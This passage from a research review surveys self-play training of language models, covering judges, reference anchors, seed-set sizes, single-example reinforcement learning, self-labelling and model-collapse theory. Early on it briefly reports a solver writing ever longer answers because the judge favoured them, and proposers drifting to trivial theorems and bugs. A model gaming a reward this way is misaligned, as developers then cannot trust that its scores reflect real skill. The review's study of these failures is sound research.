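SCOPE also needs a filter, even though it has documents. The judge rejects tasks that don't relate to the article or don't identify the people and things they mention. When Kwan and colleagues removed these checks on Qwen3-8B, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks, and the average score after three rounds was 37.4, slightly below the untrained model's. When they removed a penalty for long answers, the solver wrote increasingly long answers, because the judge tended to score them higher, and the average fell to 32.8. Both versions had scored about as well as the full system for two rounds, so a shorter experiment would have missed the problem.

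The judge's skill at writing criteria matters more than its skill at marking. Varying the marker's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average by only 0.7 points. But when a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the criteria, the average was 2.8 points lower than with the usual 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model often left out specific facts from the article, so almost any answer on the right topic could pass. Having a 32-billion-parameter model write the criteria raised the average by just 0.5 points over the usual model. A developer with a very small model may therefore need a better one to write the criteria.

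### Correct tasks that teach little

Programs can check code and formal proofs much more reliably than a judge can grade an essay, but passing these checks doesn't mean a task is worth solving.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a 7-billion-parameter model puts bugs into working programs and then fixes them. Unit tests confirm that each bug breaks the program and that each fix repairs it, but they don't show whether a person would make that mistake. The model kept getting better at fixing its own bugs, but its success with realistic bugs rose early and then fell, especially with bugs that people had written or edited.

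Choi and colleagues reduced this drift with 900 reference bugs. They mixed these into the solver's training and gave the proposer a small bonus for bugs that resembled them. The average fix rate rose from 29.1% to 36.1%. Either change alone added less than 2 percentage points.

Half of these references were mistakes that two language models had made while trying to write correct programs. A reference set of only these mistakes gave a fix rate of 32.0%, compared with 34.4% for a set of human bugs. Examples of the right kind of task can therefore help even when no person wrote them, although human examples helped more and the mixture of both worked best.

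The same problem appears in formal mathematics. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, can determine whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem is interesting. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one self-play loop, more than 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that or that". Such a theorem is true if any one of its parts is true, so it can look complicated without teaching the solver much. The conclusions also grew to almost ten times the normal length.

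### Can the model judge its own questions?

Bailey and colleagues' remedy was to add a third role, the guide, played by a frozen copy of the starting model. For each theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes an easier, related one. The guide scores it for how relevant and how clearly stated it is, and the proposer earns:

reward = guide's score × (1 − pass rate)

The reward is 0 if the solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. A theorem that the solver proves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75 with a perfect score from the guide, but only 0.15 if the guide gives it 0.2.

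With the guide, the theorems stayed about as short and simple as the human ones for all 200 rounds. Without it, the collapse became obvious after the model generated about 4 million outputs. Bailey and colleagues say they saw it only because their training runs were much longer than those in earlier studies.

The guide's effect on the final result was small. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to estimate what share of the target theorems each version would eventually prove. The estimate was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 percentage points with caution.

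The target theorems seem to matter more than the guide. The loop started with 3,323 of them, which other researchers had translated into Lean from human mathematics problems. The loop still clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems when the proposer saw these targets but had no guide, but it did no better when the proposer had neither. So this is weak evidence that a model can guide itself without human problems.

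After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, while the larger one had made four. The smaller model was also training on these theorems, so the result doesn't show that it became better at mathematics in general.

The guide needed human help too. The researchers did a long test run, looked for flaws in the theorems it produced, and revised the guide's instructions to penalize those flaws. They also expect a frozen guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because it can't learn which intermediate steps are useful as the solver improves.

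### Telling the proposer what to write

A simpler way to keep questions varied is to specify their basic features in advance. In *Tool-R0*, each prompt gives the proposer a subject area, a type of conversation, the number of software tools available and the number of tool calls the solver should need to make. The loop draws these settings at random from lists weighted by the developers. A proposer that tends to write simple weather requests, for example, might have to write a travel request that needs calls to two different tools.

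The proposer also invents the tools, so the calls can't be run, and a program instead checks that the expected call uses a listed tool, includes every required detail, and takes its values from the user's request. A call that passes can still be the wrong response, so the solver also rates how well it fits the request. Before the solver trains, the loop cuts 10,000 candidate tasks to 2,000, removing duplicates and tasks on which the solver's answers don't consistently match the expected call.

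Tool-R0's main model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved its average score on five tests from 24.9 to 47.3. (The paper gives 47.8, which doesn't match its individual scores.) Fine-tuning the same model on curated datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples gave averages between 43.6 and 46.1. Most of Tool-R0's lead comes from a single test, and without that test the best curated dataset is about a point ahead.

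It is unclear how much the specifications contributed. The researchers say that the proposer wrote repetitive tasks without them, but their ablation table has no version without specifications. Even with the specifications, the smaller models stopped improving after about three rounds. A list of settings can make the proposer cover more subjects, but it can't add knowledge that the model lacks.

### Learning from real software

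Existing software projects provide realistic material and a way to check the answers. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter model ready-to-run copies of real projects, without bug descriptions or instructions for running the tests.

The proposer explores a project, works out how to test it, introduces a bug, and weakens the tests so that they no longer detect it. The solver sees which tests the proposer removed or changed and must make the original tests pass. The loop also checks that the bug breaks working tests and that every changed file contributes to the bug. If the solver fails, its faulty repair can become a new bug to fix.

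When simply told to add a bug, the proposer tended to make trivial changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Wei and colleagues got better results by telling it to remove large pieces of code or to undo past changes recorded in the project's history. That history reflects years of human work, so the loop benefits from human examples of real changes even though nobody wrote a training question.

The model's success rate rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. It consistently outperformed a version trained on human-written bug descriptions and tests from the same projects.

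The method helped another model much less. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built their own version for Qwen3-Coder-30B, starting from 101 real software issues. The success rate on SWE-bench Pro rose only from 27.7% to 29.1%, a gain about as large as the variation between test runs. Wei and colleagues started with a model that had not yet undergone any reinforcement learning, so it may have had more room to improve.

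Difficulty was a large part of the problem. Liang and colleagues examined 63 self-made bugs, each of which the solver had tried to fix four times. The solver failed all four times on 47 and succeeded all four times on three, so it could learn nothing from 79% of the bugs.

They therefore added a stronger model as a teacher, which fixed 17 of the 47 bugs at least once. If the teacher succeeds in at least two of four attempts at a bug that the solver can't fix, the solver learns to imitate the successful repairs. The solver then tries again, and reinforcement learning uses the bugs that it now fixes some of the time, provided the teacher still does better on them. This raised the success rate to 31.7%, compared with 29.9% for a simpler way of using the same teacher. The teacher itself scored 38.5%. This approach requires a better model, so the developers of the strongest models can't use it.

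### What each anchor costs

None of these anchors requires anyone to write thousands of example questions, but each needs something from people and leaves some problems unsolved.

| Anchor | What people provide | What it controls | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter or proof checker | the software and the rules for a valid task | whether tasks work and answers are right | trivial, contrived or unrealistic tasks |
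| Documents | a choice of existing texts | the subject and the source of the answers | misread passages and errors in the text |
| Software projects | working copies of existing code | how realistic the setting is | bugs that are too easy or too hard |
| Task specifications | lists of subjects and settings | the mix and size of tasks | wrong answers and gaps in the model's knowledge |
| Frozen judge | instructions, often revised by hand | relevance and clarity | anything the judge can't recognise as good or bad |
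| Stronger teacher | access to a better model | solutions beyond the solver's reach | tasks that the teacher can't do either |

The anchors also use computing time, because the loops discard much of what they generate. SPICE may try up to 1,024 times to get a valid question from one document, and Tool-R0 throws away four of every five candidate tasks. A good seed set might reduce this waste, but these studies don't measure whether it would cost less overall.

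The best anchor depends on the subject. In programming, an interpreter is so reliable and easy to run that there is little reason to leave it out, and real projects can make the tasks more useful. For subjects such as medicine or law, documents are more promising, because the model needs facts it may not know and no program can check the answers. A few human examples could still show the proposer what a good question looks like, while the interpreter or the documents supply the answers.

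## How many human examples are enough, and when should they be used?

A developer who decides to write a seed set needs to know how large to make it. The most direct evidence comes from R-Few, which Yu, Liang and colleagues trained with 1% and 5% of WebInstruct, or about 2,300 and 11,600 human examples. The scores are averages over nine tests:

| Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Gain over R-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | Gain over R-Zero |
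|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (R-Zero) | 48.2 | | 53.7 | |
| About 2,300 | 49.9 | 1.7 | 55.1 | 1.4 |
| About 11,600 | 50.7 | 2.5 | 56.7 | 3.0 |

The early examples helped much more than the later ones. On the smaller model, the first 2,300 examples added about 0.7 points per thousand, and the next 9,300 added less than 0.1 per thousand. On the larger model, the gains were 0.6 and just under 0.2 points per thousand.

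Much of the gain from the extra 9,300 examples comes from one test, GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions. The larger seed set helped the smaller model answer nine more of them and the larger model twelve more. Without that test, the extra examples added 1.0 point on the larger model and 0.3 on the smaller, and a difference as small as 0.3 could easily be chance.

Two sizes are too few to locate a threshold. Most of the benefit might come from the first hundred examples, or it might take nearly all 2,300. R-Zero isn't a true zero-example version of R-Few, because R-Few also has a warm-up stage for its proposer. To find a threshold, researchers would need to run R-Few with, say, 0, 50, 200 and 1,000 examples, and repeat each run with a different random selection. SeRL's 500 questions and Socratic-Zero's 100 can't serve as the missing sizes, because those systems differ from R-Few in almost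 everything else.

### Training on one example

Ordinary reinforcement learning can get by on far fewer examples, at least with some models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained small models on a single mathematics problem over and over, with no self-made questions. The score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6. Training on a pool of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score. The results on six mathematics tests were also close:

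| Model | Before training | One problem | Two problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 41.3 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 19.8 |

Using only one problem still involved a lot of training. The model attempted the problem 1,024 times in every step, and its test scores kept rising long after it could solve the problem reliably. With one of the problems, its average score across six tests rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By the end, the model's reasoning on the training problem had turned into multilingual gibberish, but its solutions to the test problems still made sense.

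The researchers chose problems by training the model on the whole pool and ranking each problem by how much the model's accuracy on it varied. This requires answers to all 1,209 problems. But the ranking wasn't essential, since 12 of the 14 problems they tried individually raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points.

It is less clear what the model learns from one problem. One of the best asks for a wind speed, and its recorded answer is 12.8, although the true value is about 12.7. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried training with other answers:

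| Answer used in training | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| 12.8 (recorded) | 74.8 |
| 12.7 (correct) | 73.4 |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0 |
| 929725 (wrong, and the model never reaches it) | 64.4 |

Even the absurd answer raised the score by 28 points. No attempt earned a reward, so the gain must have come from the rest of the training objective, which includes a small bonus for varied output. Training with that bonus alone and no answer gave a score of 63.4.

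The plausible wrong answer did more harm than the absurd one because the model could produce it, and training then reinforced it. Wrong pseudo-labels in a self-play loop are always plausible in this way, since each is the answer the model gave most often. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar effect with a full dataset. When every label was wrong, the model earned more than twice as much reward as it did with correct labels, but its outputs lost variety faster and its accuracy suffered.

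Better formatting probably explains much of the gain from training on one problem. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) reports that a reward for format alone recovers most of it. The paper also rescores model outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, using a program that accepts an answer anywhere in the text. Formatting accounted for most of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside the training subject for models with 7 billion parameters, but almost none of it for one model with 32 billion.

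*One Sample to Rule Them All* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other subjects, using the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The model's average score across mathematics, the sciences and other fields rose from 6.4 to 29.2 after training on one prealgebra problem, compared with 19.5 after training on the whole MATH dataset. But putting one such problem in the prompt, with no training, raised the average to 19.4, more than half of the gain from training on one problem.

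They also had language models write a problem that combines several sciences, and it worked better than the human-written ones. The problem is to find how many photons it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The recorded answer is 2, but it seems the answer should be 3, because the bonds need 600 kilojoules per mole and two photons supply about 598.5. As with the wind problem, the slight error evidently didn't matter much.

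*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that the method worked only when the model was already well suited to the task. Extra examples mattered more for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model to write long reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues improved its average by 6.9 points with one problem, 9.4 with four and 10.5 with 16.

A very small seed set can therefore bring out an ability a model already has. But these experiments had no proposer, so they provide little evidence about how many examples would keep a proposer's questions varied and sensible over many rounds.

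### Does the loop need human questions or human answers?

A human example consists of a question and an answer, and the answer often costs more to collect. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, ICML 2026) measures how far a model can get with outside questions but no outside answers.

The researchers used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had just lied, which is impossible. Bob must therefore be a knave, and Ann a knight. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, so they could hide the true answers from the model and still use them for comparison.

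The model solves each puzzle several times and then judges each solution several times. A solution counts as right if the model approves it in enough of its judgements, for example at least 60%, and as wrong if the model rejects it that often. The method discards the rest. The model then trains on pairs of right and wrong solutions with DPO, the preference method that G-Zero also uses. In a second version of the method, the model revises solutions it has rejected and trains on the change from the rejected solution to the approved one.

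Qi and colleagues trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with up to eight. The table shows the better of the two versions after one round of training:

| Model | Before training | Model's own labels | True labels | Share of the gain without true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 87% |

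The larger the model, the less it needed the true answers, presumably because it was better at checking and correcting its own work.

The gap widened with further training. After a second stage on harder puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 44.8 with its own labels and 53.3 with true labels. Qi and colleagues describe the gap as 8 to 13 points, but the upper figure compares one stage with the model's own labels to two stages that include true labels. When the number of stages is the same, training with the model's own labels gained about 62% as much as training with true labels in both cases.

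Self-labelling made the models more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt but hardly changed how many puzzles they could solve within 32 attempts, which fits the idea of sharpening.

The method was also much less useful on open-ended material. The same model gained only 1.6 points on MATH500 with 20,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and science questions. A model can learn little from its own judgements if it can't distinguish correct arguments from merely plausible ones.

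A compromise is to have people answer some of the questions. *TraPO* (2025) reports results close to full supervision with labels for 10% of the data. It tracks each question's pass rate during training and uses the unlabelled questions whose pass rates change much like those of labelled ones. *DE-Venus* (2026) compares seven training methods that use either no labels or labels for 10% of the data, and finds that the best 10% method beats the fully supervised baseline on both groups of tests. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) also chooses which questions people should label, so that a limited budget goes to the most useful ones.

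A method that needs answers to only 10% of its questions can use a set of 10,000 questions with just 1,000 answers, but someone still has to supply all 10,000 questions. In a self-play loop, the proposer writes most of the questions, and they may be faulty in ways that human-collected questions are not. A seed set of 1,000 labelled examples might therefore help less in self-play than it does with a human-collected question set.

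Repeated self-labelling also eventually stops helping. Yu, Mou and colleagues tried a method that keeps reusing pseudo-labels the model has already selected. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third iteration, but further training brought little gain or lowered the score.

### Before, during or after self-play?

R-Few mixes human examples into every stage of training. An experiment with R-Zero suggests that saving them for the end may be better, at least for the solver.

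Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base separately on about 12,000 labelled mathematics problems, on questions R-Zero generated, and on a mixture of the two.

| Training data | Seven mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero's questions | 49.9 | 31.1 |
| Labelled problems | 50.6 | 32.1 |
| Mixture | 51.0 | 33.1 |

Training with R-Zero alone scored within a point of training on the labelled problems in both subjects, and mixing the two helped slightly. Running R-Zero first and then training on the labelled problems worked better still, beating training on the labelled problems alone by 2.35 points. The mixture's gain in mathematics was about 0.5 points.

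Huang and colleagues suggest that mixing dilutes the reliable human labels with noisy ones, whereas self-play first gives the model reasoning skills that help it use the labels. But the two-stage model also trained for more steps in total. Huang and colleagues would need to train another model on the labelled problems for just as long to show that self-play, rather than the extra steps, made the difference.

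The puzzle experiments by Qi and colleagues are a better test of order, because every run in this comparison had two stages. The first used puzzles with two or three people, and the second used puzzles with four or five.

| Labels in the first stage | Labels in the second stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| model's own | model's own | 44.8% |
| true | model's own | 48.0% |
| model's own | true | 53.3% |
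| true | true | 53.3% |

(Where the second stage used the model's own labels, the table shows the best of four settings.)

True labels helped far more in the second stage than in the first. Once the second stage had them, adding them to the first made no difference. The second stage's harder puzzles don't seem to be the main reason, although the model's own judgement is probably less reliable on them. When both stages used the easy puzzles, using the model's own labels in the first stage and true labels in the second still gave 53.2%.

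One possible explanation is that a final round of true labels corrects mistakes the model has taught itself, while self-labelling after true labels can introduce new ones. The evidence comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and one kind of puzzle, but it agrees with the R-Zero result.

Neither experiment put human examples in a proposer's prompt. Examples meant to steer the proposer must be available while it writes questions, so they can't all be saved for the end. A developer could use the same seed set both ways, by showing the proposer the questions throughout and training the solver on the answers in a final round. No published experiment seems to have done this.

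### Adding outside questions when the loop stalls

ATRI, from Wang, Li and colleagues, writes its own questions until C_t, their measure of how much each round adds, has stayed low for two rounds. It then starts taking questions from outside.

It chooses questions that resemble the model's failures. First, it divides the last round's question-and-answer pairs into those it marked correct and those it marked incorrect. It then trains a separate copy of the small Pythia-160M model on each group and measures how hard each copy finds it to predict an outside question:

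directional gain = difficulty for the copy trained on correct pairs − difficulty for the copy trained on incorrect pairs

If the average difficulty per token is 1.6 for the first copy and 1.3 for the second, the directional gain is 0.3. The positive value means the question looks more like the ones the model gets wrong. ATRI adds the question only if it is also harder to predict than the previous round's average, which rules out material the loop has already covered.

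This phase raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests from 53.55 to 55.67. Selecting questions by directional gain alone beat selecting them at random, by difficulty, by novelty or by R-Diverse's method, for every number of added questions the researchers tried. Also requiring novelty gave the best results from 1,500 questions upwards, with the biggest lead at 3,000.

ATRI uses only questions from outside sources. The model writes and checks the solutions itself, so the gain comes without human answers. The questions come from three open mathematics collections, and language models wrote or reworded many of the questions in at least one of them, MetaMathQA.

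The loop also has no true answers to identify the model's failures, so ATRI counts an answer as incorrect when it differs from the majority vote. If the majority is wrong, ATRI counts correct answers as failures. The method may still find useful questions, because a split vote often means the model is weak in that subject.

Wang, Li and colleagues showed that outside questions still help once a loop has run out of new material. They did not try adding the same questions from the start, so their result does not show that waiting is better than mixing them in earlier.

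### How much real data prevents model collapse?

In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare cases first and then most of their variety. A language model got worse much more slowly when the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each generation's training data.

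A simple example shows why the share of real data matters. Suppose we measure 100 people to estimate a population's average height, and individual heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The typical error of our estimate is 1 cm. In the next round, instead of measuring anyone, we generate 100 random heights around our estimate and take their average as the new estimate. Each round adds its own random error to the last. The table shows the typical error after 100 rounds:

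| Data used in each round | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 100 generated heights | 10 cm |
| 99 generated heights and 1 new measurement | 6.6 cm |
| 90 generated heights and 10 new measurements | 2.3 cm |
| 90 generated heights and the same 10 measurements every time | 3.8 cm |
| 100 generated heights plus all data from earlier rounds | 1.3 cm |

Without new measurements or old data, the error keeps growing, but even a small share of new measurements eventually makes it level off. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for more realistic models, showing that training stays stable if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough.

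The last row keeps the original 100 measurements and everything generated since. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved that keeping all the data also limits the error in linear regression. The squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replace the old data, but never exceeds about 1.6 times its first-round value if the data accumulate.

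*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), only appears to contradict this. It shows that as little as 1% of synthetic data can do lasting harm, but it examines whether a model keeps improving as the dataset grows and the mix stays the same. Suppose generated heights are 2 cm too tall on average and make up a tenth of the data. The estimated average height will then stay about 0.2 cm too high, however many heights we add in the same proportions.

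The row with the same ten measurements most resembles a seed set, because a loop reuses the same human examples in every round. Those ten measurements alone would give a typical error of 3.2 cm, so here the generated data made the estimate slightly worse. If this were a good model of self-play, a developer would do better to train on the seed set and skip the loop.

### Why the theory fits self-play only in part

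Self-play loops can do better than the height example because they filter what they generate and can get outside information from an interpreter or a document. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that filtering training data with even an imperfect verifier could prevent collapse, both in a mathematical task and in news summarisation. A majority vote is a weaker safeguard because it accepts mistakes that most of the answers share.

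Another difference is that collapse theory usually measures how well a model reproduces the original data, including its rare cases, whereas a solver is supposed to move away from its original distribution, which contains many wrong answers. Losing variety does harm only when correct methods or useful kinds of question disappear along with the mistakes.

The training also differs from the theory, which mostly describes a model that learns to imitate a dataset. GRPO also steers the model away from low-scoring answers and limits the size of each update. This can slow or redirect the process, but it can't correct a wrong reward.

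The proposer fits the theory better than the solver does. R-Zero's proposer replaces its old questions with new ones each round, with no check on whether the new ones are still meaningful. R-Diverse, which reuses some earlier questions, is closer to accumulating data, and it improved for longer. But a model generated those earlier questions too, so reusing them preserves variety without adding human information.

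The theory therefore gives no minimum share of human data for a loop like R-Few. The percentages in R-Few's results refer to how much of WebInstruct the researchers used, not to the share of human data in the loop. If every human example passed the difficulty filter once, the 5% set would make up more than a fifth of the solver's training questions, and the 1% set a little under a twentieth. The proposer receives human examples equally often with either set.
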